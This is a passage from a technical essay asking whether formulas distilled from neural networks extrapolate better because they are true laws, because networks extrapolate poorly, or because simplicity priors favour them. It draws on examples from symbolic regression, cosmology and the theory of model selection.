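The three validation years test prediction at later times but hardly at new distances. Between 2010 and 2013, the Earth went round the Sun three more times at the same distance as before. Neptune entered a part of its orbit that the training data lacked, but it stayed about 30 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and the random rotations had already made direction irrelevant.

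The network may still have had to extrapolate a little. Once a predicted planet drifts off its true orbit, the network has to compute forces for an arrangement of bodies that never occurred. The team added random noise to the training positions to prepare it for this.

The team also made some use of the validation years in finding the formula. They stopped training when the error on those years stopped improving, and in the 2021 version they took the points for the formula search from them. This probably matters little, because the search fitted the network's forces at those points, not the true accelerations.

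Lemos and colleagues claim much more for the formula than these three years could support. They write that because it is correct, "it should generalize to any scale", and that it can model the dynamics of galaxies while the network cannot. The experiment included no galaxies, and the Sun's path around the centre of the Milky Way is some fifty million times wider than Neptune's orbit. The team recognised the formula as Newton's law, so everything else physicists know about that law supports using it at other scales (though the outer stars of galaxies move faster than the law predicts from visible matter alone). This argument starts from the formula's truth and concludes that it will extrapolate, whereas the question is whether extrapolating better than the network shows that a formula is true.

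Solar-system orbits could not have established the claim on their own. *Testing the Newton law at long distances* considers a modified law with two extra constants, a strength α and a range λ. In the standard version of this modification, the force is Newton's multiplied by

1 + α(1 + r/λ)e^(−r/λ)

Physicists look for such a departure by checking, for instance, whether Mars and the Earth obey Kepler's third law with the same constant. Suppose that α = 1 and λ is 10,000 astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Out to Neptune, at 30 AU, the factor stays at 2 to within a few parts in a million. That variation is far too small to detect with a network that is wrong by 4%, and anyone fitting G would absorb the 2 into it without noticing. Far beyond 10,000 AU, the factor drops to 1, and the fitted Newtonian formula would give twice the true force.

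Researchers tend to be more careful when there is no formula to recognise. The network in *Learning Schwarzschild Geodesic Motion with Lagrangian Neural Networks* (2026) accurately reproduces orbits around a black hole within the range of distances it was trained on. The paper leaves open whether the network is accurate far outside that range, where gravity is as weak as in the solar system.

### Holding out the outer planets

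A stricter test would train on the inner planets, Mercury to Mars, which stay within about 1.7 AU of the Sun, and predict the motion of the outer planets, which orbit at 5 to 30 AU. The team would also have to leave the outer planets' moons out of the training data and redo the search from scratch on the smaller data set.

Such a test could expose errors that are hard to detect in the training range. Suppose the search had returned a force proportional to 1/(r² + 0.02r³), with r in AU, which the four permitted operations can easily express. If its constant is chosen to give the right force at the Earth, the formula is about 1% too strong at Mercury and 1% too weak at Mars, and the network's errors are larger than that. But the formula is 8% too weak at Jupiter and 36% too weak at Neptune.

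Newton's formula would pass, so the informative results would be how badly the network did and whether any of the wrong formulas from the search also passed. However, the network needs a mass for each body as an input, and it would have no learned mass for Jupiter. Newton's formula doesn't need one to predict Jupiter's path around the Sun, because Jupiter's own mass cancels out.

No one seems to have published this test for a distilled formula. The closest experiment tested only a network. In *Machine learning and serving of discrete field theories* (2019), the physicist Hong Qin trained a small network on simulated orbits of Mercury, Venus, the Earth, Mars, the dwarf planet Ceres and Jupiter. The network learned a function that lets a computer calculate a body's next position from its last two. Qin then used this function to predict the paths of imaginary spacecraft launched from the orbits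 of the Earth and Mercury at higher speeds, some fast enough to escape the Sun. The predictions agreed very well with Newton's laws, although every training orbit was a closed ellipse. Small discrepancies appeared beyond about 7 AU, where there were no training orbits.

That is a mild extrapolation in distance, since Jupiter is at 5 AU, and the network performed fairly well. In *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026), forces read out from another network trained on orbits had the right direction at Uranus's distance, but their strength had drifted. Neither experiment compares a network with a formula distilled from it, so neither shows how large the formula's advantage would be.

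### What a known answer can test

The solar-system experiment is a positive control for distillation, a test of the method on a case where the right answer is already known. It shows that a network can learn a force law and 30 unknown masses at once, and that a search can then extract the law from the network. This was not trivial, because the distances in the training data span a factor of more than a hundred thousand.

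The solar-system experiment is a positive control for the method, but it can't show that good extrapolation is evidence of a law. Before anyone trained the network, scientists were already nearly certain that Newton's formula describes planetary orbits to within a percent. Three more years of correct predictions could not noticeably increase that certainty. If the formula had predicted those years badly, the team would have looked for a bug in their code.

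Comparing Newton's formula with the candidates that the search rejected comes closer to testing the inference. The team used the highest-scoring formulas to predict orbits over the validation years, and Newton's had the lowest error, so predictive success did pick out the true formula here. But the alternatives were weak. Only two of the formulas whose errors the team plotted contained the masses, and a formula without masses can't describe both the Sun's pull on Jupiter and Jupiter's pull on its moons.

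In the journal version, Lemos and colleagues (2023) conclude that their results demonstrate the method's ability to discover unknown laws. The failed run without the second law is a reason for caution about this. The team knew that run had failed because they knew the masses and the formula it should have found. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) likewise relied on the known law to show that the force laws it distilled from a transformer trained on orbits were wrong. If the law had been unknown, Lemos's team would have had two networks that fitted the data about equally well, and no answer to compare them with.

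## The view that networks extrapolate badly, so beating one proves little

In both the dark-matter and the solar-system experiments, the formula predicted held-out data better than the network did, either because the formula was good or because the network was bad. Neural networks make characteristic errors outside their training range, and mathematicians can predict some of these errors from the network's design alone.

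### Straight lines and plateaus

Each unit in a neural network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a fixed activation function. A very common one, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Its graph is two straight pieces joined at a corner, so the output of a ReLU network also consists of straight pieces. Where there are data, the network can approximate a curve with many short pieces, but beyond the last corner its output continues in a straight line. Cranmer and colleagues knew of this weakness and wrote that the learned parts of such networks "extrapolate linearly".

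The last corner could in principle lie far outside the training data, which would let the network curve for a long way. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that this tends not to happen. Their theorem is about a two-layer ReLU network f trained to minimise squared error. Start at the origin and move a distance t in some direction v. Over a further step h, the network's average slope is

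[f((t + h)v) − f(tv)] / h

As t grows, this slope approaches a constant and is within ε of it once t is of order 1/ε. Going ten times as far out therefore brings the slope roughly ten times closer to that constant.

The proof assumes an infinitely wide network with a particular kind of random starting weights, trained in infinitely small steps (the neural tangent kernel regime). Real networks meet none of these conditions exactly, so Xu and colleagues also trained networks of many depths and widths and fitted straight lines to their predictions outside the training range. The R² of these fits, which is 1 for a perfect line, was always above 0.99. The networks could not extrapolate quadratics, cosines or square roots.

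The networks could extrapolate linear functions, but this depended on the training data. In a second theorem, Xu and colleagues proved that, given enough data, the network converges to the correct linear function if the training data cover every direction from the origin. When they restricted some inputs to positive values or held one input fixed, the errors were much larger. Masses and distances are never negative, so physical data can easily break this condition unless someone recentres them.

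The straight-line theorem also applies only far from the origin. *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kim, 2025) examines the reverse case, where the training data are extremely far from the origin in one direction and the network predicts at a point near it. An infinitely wide ReLU network follows a quadratic curve there.

Networks with other activation functions fail differently. The tanh and sigmoid functions are S-shaped curves that level off at both ends, and networks built from them level off too. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, proved this for networks with one input and one output. If b is the upper edge of the training range, there are constants c, C and κ such that

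|f(x) − c| ≤ C·e^(−κ(x − b)) as x → ∞

and the same holds in the other direction. The proof follows the signal through the network. Each unit in the first layer receives a multiple of x plus a constant. As x grows, this sum either grows without limit or stays the same, so the unit's output approaches a fixed value exponentially fast. The second layer then receives almost constant inputs, and so on up to the output.

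Dakhmouche and Gorji summarise this as convergence to a constant "as it approaches the border of the training domain". Their proof doesn't show that the network levels off there, because C and κ depend on the network's weights, and a network with small weights can follow a trend well past b before levelling off.

They blame poor extrapolation on a lack of variety in the network's building blocks. To add some, they combined several sigmoid networks of different depths into one and compared it with a standard network. These are the mean squared errors outside the training range:

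| Function to learn | Standard network | Altered network |
|---|---|---|
| Sine | 1.172 | 0.082 |
| Complex periodic function | 1.592 | 0.416 |
| Quadratic | 0.218 | 0.149 |
| Tanh | 0.0018 | 0.0076 |

The standard network did so badly on the sine that the formula y = 0 would have beaten it. A sine stays between −1 and 1, so the mean squared error of y = 0 can't exceed 1.

On tanh, the altered network's error was about four times the standard network's. Tanh is the only function in the table that levels off as sigmoids do, and a single sigmoid unit can represent it exactly, since tanh(x) = 2·sigmoid(2x) − 1. Levelling off is usually a fault of the standard network, but here it was an advantage. The altered network is still a sum of sigmoid networks, so by the same proposition it must also level off eventually and can't follow a sine forever. On electricity data, its error was 23% lower than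 the standard network's over the shortest forecasting window but only 1% lower over the longest.

Xu and colleagues similarly found that tanh networks extrapolated tanh functions, provided the training range was wide enough, but not other functions. Two-layer networks with quadratic units extrapolated quadratics, while four-layer ones did not. A network seems to extrapolate well when its activation function happens to suit the function it is learning.

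Layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a layer to a standard mean and spread, also affects how a network extrapolates. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that one such operation anywhere in an infinitely wide network keeps its average prediction, taken over random starting weights, within fixed limits. In the paper's experiments, plain ReLU networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while networks with layer normalisation soon levelled off. Levelling off is safer, but no more accurate if the true function keeps rising.

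Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found another kind of levelling off in networks for images and text. As the inputs became less familiar, the predictions often drifted towards the best guess one could make without seeing the input, which for squared error is the average of the training outputs. They also found exceptions, such as inputs designed to fool the network. Their result is about inputs with very many components, whereas the message function in a graph network for planets takes only a handful.

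### A false formula that wins easily

Suppose a force is exactly 1/r². A researcher trains a network on distances from 1 to 2, then uses it to predict the force at r = 4, where the true value is 0.0625.

*Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (Hanin, 2021) considers ReLU networks with one input and one hidden layer that fit every data point exactly, using the smallest possible weights. It proves that beyond the data, these networks continue the line through the last two points. Suppose the data follow an attractive force of 1/r² and end at r = 2. If the points are close together, the line has the slope of 1/r² at r = 2, which is −2/2³ = −0.25. The line starts at 0.25, so it reaches zero at r = 3 and −0.25 at r = 4. The network therefore predicts repulsion beyond r = 3.

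For a tanh network, suppose that it levels off exactly at the edge of the data and keeps predicting 0.25. (A real one would probably fall a little further first, and might end up near the truth by luck.)

The false formula 4·exp(−r ln 4) is an exponential decay that matches the true force at both ends of the training range, with values of 1 at r = 1 and 0.25 at r = 2.

| | Value at r = 4 | Error | Value at r = 10 | Error |
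|---|---|---|---|---|
| True force, 1/r² | 0.0625 | | 0.01 | |
| Straight line | −0.25 | 0.3125 | −1.75 | 1.76 |
| Constant | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 4·exp(−r ln 4) | 0.0156 | 0.0469 | 0.000004 | 0.01 |
| No force at all | 0 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.01 |

At r = 4, the straight line's error is nearly seven times that of the false formula, and the constant's error is four times that of the false formula. Predicting zero force is also more accurate than either the line or the constant. So is any formula that equals 0.25 at r = 2 and then decreases without going below zero, and a great many such formulas must be false.

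The lead over the network is also a poor measure of how good the formula is. Between r = 4 and r = 10, the false formula goes from four times too weak to about 2,600 times too weak. Over the same range, its lead over the straight line grows from a factor of 7 to 176, because the line gets worse even faster.

Inside the training range, the false formula is up to 13% too strong, and a well-trained network would be more accurate. The researcher would therefore find that the formula predicts worse than the network inside that range but better outside it. The dark-matter formula showed the same pattern.

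A search that can use division would find 1/r² in clean data, so this mistake is unlikely. How badly the network extrapolates also depends on how the researcher presents the data. The solar-system team used logarithms, which turn 1/r² into a straight line that a ReLU network can extend correctly. Their test also barely went beyond the training distances, so such a crude failure probably doesn't explain why Newton's formula beat their network.

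However, a false formula can extrapolate better than its network on real data. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a small network on California housing data from the middle 80% of the income distribution. He then fitted a linear formula to the network's outputs, producing a weighted sum of housing statistics that nobody would call a law. On held-out data from the same income range, the formula's typical error (the root mean squared error) was 0.718 and the network's was 0.519. For the tenth with the highest incomes, the formula's error was 0.841 and the network's was 0.927, though the formula was less accurate than the network for the lowest tenth.

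Weak baselines have also misled researchers in a neighbouring field, the use of machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow and related problems. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviews this work. In 76 articles, researchers claimed to have beaten a standard numerical method, but in 60 of these they had compared their method with a weak baseline. When McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger standard methods, the standard method did better in seven. In distillation the network is the baseline, and it may be a very weak one outside its training range.

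### Where the formula stops describing the network

If a formula predicts better than its network, their predictions must differ on average by at least the gap between their average errors. On the withheld halos, the network's average error was 0.142 and the formula's was 0.0892, so their predictions differed by at least 0.05 on average.

At the withheld densities, the network was computing something different from the formula, so the formula is not simply a law that the network had learned, put into symbols. The network may still have helped a great deal with finding the formula, by splitting the problem into parts that a search could handle. But at best, the formula describes the network only within the training range.

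A formula that matched the network everywhere would extrapolate no better than the network. Researchers can run a network on any input, including inputs for which they have no measurements. In the 1/r² example, they could include the ReLU network's outputs at r = 3 and r = 4, which are 0 and −0.25, in the search. The resulting formula would match the network more closely but describe the force less accurately. A distilled formula can extrapolate better than the network only because the search fits it to the network's outputs where the network is accurate.

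How closely a simplification matches a network within the training range is therefore a poor guide to how closely it matches outside that range. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this on small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. They trained the transformers on strings of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep, and tested how well the transformers predicted the right closing bracket. Then they simplified part of the attention mechanism, which determines how much the model draws on each earlier symbol.

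One simplification reduced the vectors that determine attention to as few as four dimensions. On familiar bracket structures, this left nearly all the predictions unchanged. On new structures, the original model was still almost perfect, but the simplified one often gave different answers. In most of the divergences that Friedman and colleagues found, the simplified model did worse than the original, unlike the formula in the dark-matter test.

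Another simplification made the model attend only to the highest-scoring symbol. The simplified model closely matched the original on every test except the one with deeper nesting than in training, where the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified model did slightly better. Friedman and colleagues attribute this to a good match between the simplification and the algorithm that solves the task. Even so, anyone using the simplified model to predict the original's behaviour would have overestimated its accuracy.

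These were small models, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. When they repeated the experiment with computer code, the simplified models became less faithful on new programming languages but not on more deeply nested code in the familiar language.

*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about language models. The paper studied tools that describe a network's internal activity as a combination of features from a learned dictionary. Unfamiliar inputs change the directions in which the activity is strongest, so a dictionary fitted to familiar inputs no longer matches those directions. The team largely fixed this by running the network on unfamiliar inputs and realigning the dictionary with the recorded activity. They didn't need correct answers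 because the aim was to match the network, including its mistakes.

Whether a formula's disagreement with its network is a problem depends on what the formula is for. Someone who wants to predict how the network will behave in a new situation needs a formula that matches the network there. In the 1/r² example, the false formula would predict a weak attraction where the network outputs a repulsion, so a formula that extrapolates better can hide the network's failure. The disagreement doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know about the force, but the network then no longer counts as evidence for the formula, which needs support from measurements.

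High fidelity also can't reveal what the network has missed. In *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, Hara and Hino (2026) analysed a mathematical model in which a student network learns to copy a teacher network, but the truth depends on a factor the teacher can't represent. They proved that strengthening this factor leaves the student's error against the teacher unchanged while raising its error against the truth. They also cite earlier work on linear models in which a student came closer to the truth than its imperfect teacher. A student can average out a teacher's random errors, but it can't recover a missing factor by copying.

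A formula with a few constants can't follow every small wobble in the network's output, so it may beat the network by smoothing the wobbles away and coming closer to the truth. It would then be a better summary of what the network learned from the data, though it could still have the wrong form.

### The formula's own error

Defenders of the formula can reply that the size of its own error is better evidence than its lead over the network. In the 1/r² example, a formula beats the straight line at r = 4 if it gives any value between −0.25 and 0.375. To come within 1% of the truth, it must give a value between about 0.0619 and 0.0631, an interval 500 times narrower. A false formula is much less likely to fall in that interval by luck, and if it does, it will probably be off by more than 1% at r = 10. The true form with a constant that is 1% off would be 1% off at both distances.

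This reply seems logically right to me, and it strengthens the case for the solar-system formula. After the refit, that formula predicted orbits as well as Newtonian gravity with the correct masses did, which is a demanding standard independent of the network.

The dark-matter formula's error rose by only about a tenth on the withheld halos, which is better evidence that it captures a true law than its lead over the network. But an error that rises little can still be large. The error of Eshbaugh's linear formula rose by only 17% in the highest-income tenth because it was already large.

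We can't tell whether the dark-matter formula's error is small without knowing how accurately the best possible formula could predict a halo's surroundings from its neighbours. Nobody has an exact law from which to calculate that limit, but the network's error on the training halos was about a fifth lower than the formula's. Unless the network had memorised noise, the formula misses some predictable structure in the densities, even within the range where the researchers fitted it.

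## The view that the preference for short formulas does the work

When Newton's formula outperformed their network, Lemos and colleagues credited the search's bias toward simplicity. A short formula can't take many shapes, so once its constants fit the training data, it has little room to go wrong elsewhere. On this view, a formula may extrapolate well because it is short, and many other short formulas that fit the data, including false ones, would have done about as well.

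### Why a false formula can extrapolate well

Suppose the true curve is e^(x/2), and a researcher has 100 measurements spread evenly from x = −1 to x = 1, each with random noise of about 0.1. The researcher doesn't know the true form and fits polynomials, all of which have the wrong form. These are the typical errors one would calculate for each polynomial, inside the range and at x = 2, where the true value is 2.72:

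| Polynomial | Constants | Typical error from −1 to 1 | Typical error at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 0.041 | 0.65 |
| Quadratic | 3 | 0.018 | 0.22 |
| Cubic | 4 | 0.020 | 0.47 |
| Quartic | 5 | 0.022 | 1.7 |
| Quintic | 6 | 0.024 | 6.4 |

Inside the range, the quadratic and the quintic are almost equally good. At x = 2, the quadratic is nearly 30 times as accurate, although it is just as false. With perfect data, the quintic could come closer to e^(x/2), but its extra constants also respond to the noise, and the resulting errors grow very quickly outside the range. The straight line is hardly affected by noise, but can't follow the curve.

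A distilled formula may beat its network in the same way, by being too stiff to copy the network's small errors.

Having few constants doesn't guarantee mild behaviour, however. The formula θxˣ has only one constant, θ, and it eventually grows faster than any exponential.

### Putting a price on length

The dark-matter and solar-system teams chose the formula with the highest score, −Δlog(error)/Δ(complexity). A score of 0.5 means that each added node divides the error by e^0.5, about 1.65.

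The score is a rule of thumb. Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2023), in *Priors For Symbolic Regression*, point out that it need not favour the true formula even with unlimited data. As measurements accumulate, each formula's average error approaches a fixed value, and so does its score. If a false formula has the highest score by then, more measurements won't change that. The score is also defined only for formulas on the front, so it can't select a true formula that is very slightly less accurate than another of the same length.

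The rule also doesn't always keep formulas short. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025), in *Bayesian symbolic regression*, ran PySR with its default settings on points scattered around the line −2.3 + 4.1x. PySR found the line when there was little noise, but overfitted badly when there was a lot.

Minimum description length is a more principled rule. Imagine sending the measurements to a colleague in two parts. The first part is a formula with its constants, and the second is the list of corrections that turn the formula's predictions into the actual measurements. A longer formula makes the first part longer, but if it fits better, it makes the second part shorter. The rule selects the formula with the shortest total message. Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022), in *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, calculate the length as

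L = −log ℒ + k log n + Σⱼ log cⱼ − (p/2) log 3 + Σᵢ (½ log Iᵢᵢ + log |θᵢ|)

Here ℒ is the probability of the data under the formula with its best constants, so −log ℒ is the code length of the corrections. The formula has k nodes and uses n different symbols, and each node adds log n. The cⱼ are any whole numbers that appear when the program simplifies the formula. The remaining terms are the code length of the p fitted constants θᵢ. Iᵢᵢ measures how sharply the fit worsens when θᵢ changes, because a constant that must be set more precisely takes more digits to send. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

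The formula θx², for instance, has five nodes (×, θ, ×, x and x) and three different symbols, so describing its form takes 5 log 3, or about 5.5, nats.

Bayesian methods reach something similar from probability theory. They start with a prior probability P(f) for each formula f and update it:

P(f | data) ∝ P(f) × ∫ P(data | f, θ) P(θ | f) dθ

The integral averages the fit over all possible values of the constants, not just the best ones. A formula with many constants may fit superbly for a few combinations of values and badly for most, and the average counts this against it. Guimerà, Reichardt and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian machine scientist*, use the approximation

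−log P(f | data) ≈ BIC/2 − log P(f) + constant, with BIC = −2 log ℒ + (p + 1) log N

where N is the number of measurements and the extra 1 stands for the unknown noise level. Each added constant costs ½ log N. With 1,000 measurements, that is about 3.5 nats, so a formula must make the data about 32 times as probable to justify one more constant.

The prior still has to come from somewhere. Giving every formula the same probability would favour complicated ones as a group, because there are exponentially more of them. Guimerà, Reichardt and colleagues counted the operators in 4,080 formulas from Wikipedia and set

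P(f) ∝ exp[−Σₒ (αₒnₒ + βₒnₒ²)]

where nₒ is the number of times operator o appears in f. They chose αₒ and βₒ to reproduce how often each operator occurs in the collection and how much that number varies. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo concede that this choice is in a sense arbitrary, but argue that it is at least explicit. The description length contains a hidden prior too, since a cost of k log n amounts to dividing a formula's probability by n for every node. What counts as short then depends on the operator set.

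Guimerà and Sales-Pardo also note that the prior matters less as data accumulate, because log P(f) stays fixed while the evidence grows with N. This is reassuring when fitting measurements, but less so in distillation, where the data are a network's outputs and a researcher can generate as many as they like. If the search treats a million outputs as a million independent measurements, the preference for short formulas becomes negligible, and the highest-scoring formula is the one that copies the network most closely, including its errors. The strength of that preference therefore depends largely on the researcher's choices.

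### A short formula for the expanding universe

Bartlett and colleagues tested description length on a problem with a well-supported answer. In standard cosmology, the square of the universe's expansion rate H is

H² = θ₀ + θ₁x³

where x is 1 plus the redshift, the fraction by which the expansion has stretched light on its way to us. A higher redshift means an earlier time. The constant term comes from dark energy and the x³ term from matter, which was more tightly packed in the past.

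Most search programs might simply miss the best formula. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, calls the probability of this unknown and probably significant. To rule it out, Bartlett's team generated every formula of up to ten nodes from their operator set, 5.2 million in all, and fitted them to two sets of data. One had 32 measurements of the expansion rate based on the ages of old stars, and the other had 1,590 exploding stars. This table compares the winning formula with the standard law for each set, with costs in nats:

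| Data | Formula for H² | Corrections | Form | Constants | Total | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old stars | θ₀x² | 8.36 | 5.49 | 2.53 | 16.39 | 1 |
| Old stars | θ₀ + θ₁x³ | 7.28 | 12.48 | 3.76 | 23.51 | 39 |
| Exploding stars | θ₀xˣ | 706.18 | 6.93 | 5.11 | 718.22 | 1 |
| Exploding stars | θ₀ + θ₁x³ | 701.85 | 12.48 | 8.81 | 723.13 | 37 |

The standard law fits both data sets better than the winning formula does, but not by enough to make up for its greater length. Ranking by fit alone would not have put the standard law first on the exploding stars either, since more than 200 formulas fit that data better.

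Almost all the leading formulas agree up to a redshift of about 1, where most of the data lie. For the winning formula, xˣ, Bartlett and colleagues attribute this agreement to a coincidence. In terms of the redshift z, xˣ is 1 + z + z² + ½z³ and so on, while the standard law is proportional to 1 + 3Ωz + 3Ωz² + Ωz³, where Ω is matter's share of the universe's energy today. Since Ω is about 0.315, 3Ω is about 0.945, so the two expressions are nearly the same through the z² term.

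They diverge at higher redshifts. With the constants fitted to the exploding stars, xˣ gives an expansion rate 1% above the standard law's at redshift 0.5 and 10% above it at redshift 1. At redshift 3, it gives 3.4 times the standard rate, and at redshift 9, about 5,500 times. Bartlett and colleagues write that when data are scarce, simpler formulas are "more likely to have reasonable extrapolation behaviour". That may be true on average, but here the formula ranked first under the rule has just one constant and extrapolates very badly.

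Bartlett and colleagues (2023) tried to fix this by changing the prior. Counting operators can't distinguish sin(sin(x₀ + x₁)) from sin(x₀) + sin(x₁), though a physicist would find the second much more plausible. So they trained a simple language model on 161 scientific equations. It assigns each symbol a probability that depends on the operator above it in the expression tree. When they replaced the k log n term with this prior, the formulas with xˣ disappeared from the top four, and the standard law rose to fourth place.

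With the same data, the standard law ranked 37th under one preference for simplicity and 4th under another. The law was the same length in both rankings, and the improvement came from knowledge of what physicists' equations usually look like. Anyone who credits the preference for simplicity with good extrapolation therefore has to say which preference they mean.

More or better data can also make the law rank first. Bartlett and colleagues simulated measurements of the expansion rate from the standard law. With errors of 20%, as in the 32 real measurements from old stars, it took about 1,000 simulated measurements for the law to have the shortest description. With errors of 5%, ten were enough.

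### Why the theory of model selection stops at the edge of the data

A respectable theory supports penalising extra constants. Judging a formula on the data used to fit it overestimates its accuracy. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike showed that, under certain conditions, when accuracy is measured by the log-likelihood, log ℒ, the overestimate is on average p, the number of constants. His criterion therefore ranks formulas by −2 log ℒ + 2p. The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober used this result in 1994 to explain why simpler theories often predict better.

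But the result applies to new data from the same source as the old data, which for a formula means the same range of inputs. For the polynomials, noise contributes an average squared error inside the range that is proportional to the number of constants, so the error is three times as large for the quintic, which has six constants, as for the line, which has two. At x = 2, it is about 31,000 times as large. A penalty that counts constants is therefore right inside the range but far too small outside it, by an amount that depends on the functional form and the distance from the range. The penalty also doesn't account for the error from having the wrong form, which the data inside the range may barely reveal.

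Forster made a similar point in 2000, arguing that errors of extrapolation differ from errors in estimating constants, and that the standard criteria are therefore incomplete versions of Occam's razor. That year, the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and Yi-Min Wang proposed comparing models by fitting their constants to data from one experimental design and testing their predictions in a new one.

Good generalization doesn't always involve extrapolation. *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data* (Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues, 2022) reports nearly optimal generalization for formulas chosen by the Bayesian method, but the test data were generated in the same way as the training data, with both inputs between −2 and 2. When the noise was low, the chosen formulas were as accurate as the noise allowed, while the error of a ReLU network did not fall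 below a certain level. The formulas had this advantage without extrapolating because a short formula did generate the data, so the method could find it exactly, whereas the network had to approximate the curve between the training points.

### One set of candidates, very different extrapolations

A single search can return formulas that fit the data well but extrapolate very differently. Fall and Gaba (2026), in *Data-derived extrapolation priors for post-hoc Pareto reranking in symbolic regression*, call the ones that extrapolate badly impostors. In their main example, they took 50 points with x between −2 and 2 from the quadratic −1.793 + 0.125x + 0.163x², added a little noise, and ran PySR. They tested the candidate formulas between x = 3 and x = 5. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the average of the test data, and negative for anything worse.

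| Formula | Complexity | Mean squared error in training | R² inside the range | R² outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.579 | 1 | 0.0557 | 0.00 | −12.6 |
| exp(x − 2.146) − 1.808 | 6 | 0.0102 | 0.82 | −43.1 |
| sin(0.167x + 0.608)·(x − 3.148) | 10 | 0.00139 | 0.98 | 0.48 |

By default, PySR chose the exponential. It predicts 15.6 at x = 5, where the true value is 2.9. Even the constant extrapolates better. The longest of the three formulas extrapolates best, so in this case a stronger preference for accuracy over brevity would have helped.

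None of the three has the true form, and no quadratic remained on the front. But the sine formula is close to a quadratic. Expanding the sine and multiplying out gives roughly −1.798 + 0.140x + 0.162x² − 0.006x³. The first three terms nearly match the true formula, and the rest hardly matter until x gets large. So a formula with a false form can extrapolate tolerably for a while because it approximates the true one, but its error grows with distance. The sine formula is off by 0.2 at x = 3 and by 1.1 at x = 5.

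The exponential's training error is seven times the sine formula's, so Fall and Gaba overstate how close the two are when they describe them as nearly tied. If these three formulas were the only ones on the front, the sine would have the better score, 0.50 to 0.34, so PySR's choice must have depended on something else, such as the other candidates.

Their figures on how common the problem is also need to be read with care. In 22 of 100 PySR runs on 20 formulas of their own, the front held both a candidate with R² below −10 outside the range and another with R² above 0.5. On 20 formulas from SRBench, a standard collection of test problems, this happened in 49 of 100 runs. But they counted these runs whether or not the two candidates fit the training data about equally well. A front always includes very short formulas that fit badly, and in the example above the constant would qualify as the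 bad candidate. The figures show that good and terrible extrapolators are often on the same front, which makes the choice between them important, but not how often the training data are insufficient to make that choice.

To choose better, Fall and Gaba look at the data near the edges of the training range. They fit a small quadratic to the ten points nearest each edge, which gives an estimated slope m̂ and curvature ĉ there, with uncertainties σₘ and σ꜀. Each candidate formula f has its own slope and curvature at the edge, and its mismatch is

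D(f) = Σ [(m_f − m̂)²/σₘ² + (c_f − ĉ)²/σ꜀²]

summed over both edges. The method discards candidates with D above 9.49 and looks for a simple one among those left. If none are left, or the new choice fits the training data much worse, it keeps PySR's choice.

This is sensible, since a formula that already bends the wrong way at the edge will probably go wrong beyond it. But slopes and curvatures are hard to estimate from ten noisy points. In the example, the estimated curvature at x = 2 was −0.14 ± 1.22. Fall and Gaba call the exponential's curvature of 0.86 inconsistent with this estimate, although it is within the stated uncertainty.

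On Fall and Gaba's own formulas, the share of runs with R² above 0.5 outside the range rose from 14% to 34% with the method. On SRBench it made no difference overall, with 60% for both the method and PySR's default. Fall and Gaba suggest that the candidate formulas there often have similar slopes and curvatures at the edges, so the data near the edges can't distinguish between them.

Another of their results is more informative about simplicity. They also applied a version of minimum description length to the same candidates from their own formulas. Description length and the default score both reward brevity, but description length picked an acceptable extrapolator two and a half times as often, though still only 35% of the time.

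### Are nature's laws short?

Defenders of the true-law view can accept much of this and still reply that preferring short formulas favors true ones, because the laws of nature tend to be short. If they are right, a formula can extrapolate well both because it is short and because it is a law.

The best statistical evidence on the form of physical laws comes from *Statistical Patterns in the Equations of Physics* (Constantin, Bartlett and colleagues, 2024), which analyses four collections: 100 equations from Richard Feynman's lectures, 78 named equations from Wikipedia, 852 from a handbook of physics formulas, and 71 proposed formulas for the energy of the inflaton, a hypothetical field in the very early universe. The paper counts every variable, constant and operation as a symbol.

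The formulas are indeed fairly short. They average 11 or 12 symbols in the first three collections and 19 for the inflaton. Counted the same way, the dark-matter formula has about 20, which is long for a physics equation but not extraordinary.

The main finding is that when symbols are ranked from most to least common, the frequency of the symbol at rank r falls roughly as e^(−r/3), so each is about 72% as common as the one before. Variables, constants, multiplication and division dominate. Functions of a single quantity, such as squares, exponentials and sines, make up less than a seventh of the symbols in the first three collections, whereas they would make up about a third in random formulas of the same sizes.

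This gives some support to priors based on known equations, like the one that promoted the standard law of cosmology, but less to brevity itself. The laws were compared with random formulas of the same lengths, so the comparison can't show that laws are shorter than one should expect. The collections also contain only what people chose to write down as a formula. Constantin and colleagues left out laws that contain derivatives or integrals, including many of the most fundamental ones, and a process that no short formula describes would never appear in a handbook of formulas.

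Constantin and colleagues consider several explanations for the pattern. Units must match on both sides of an equation, which encourages multiplication and division and makes exponentials awkward. Physicists also like forms that are familiar and easy to communicate. The pattern may also reflect something about nature itself, and the team reports that preliminary experiments with artificially evolved laws give some support to this explanation.

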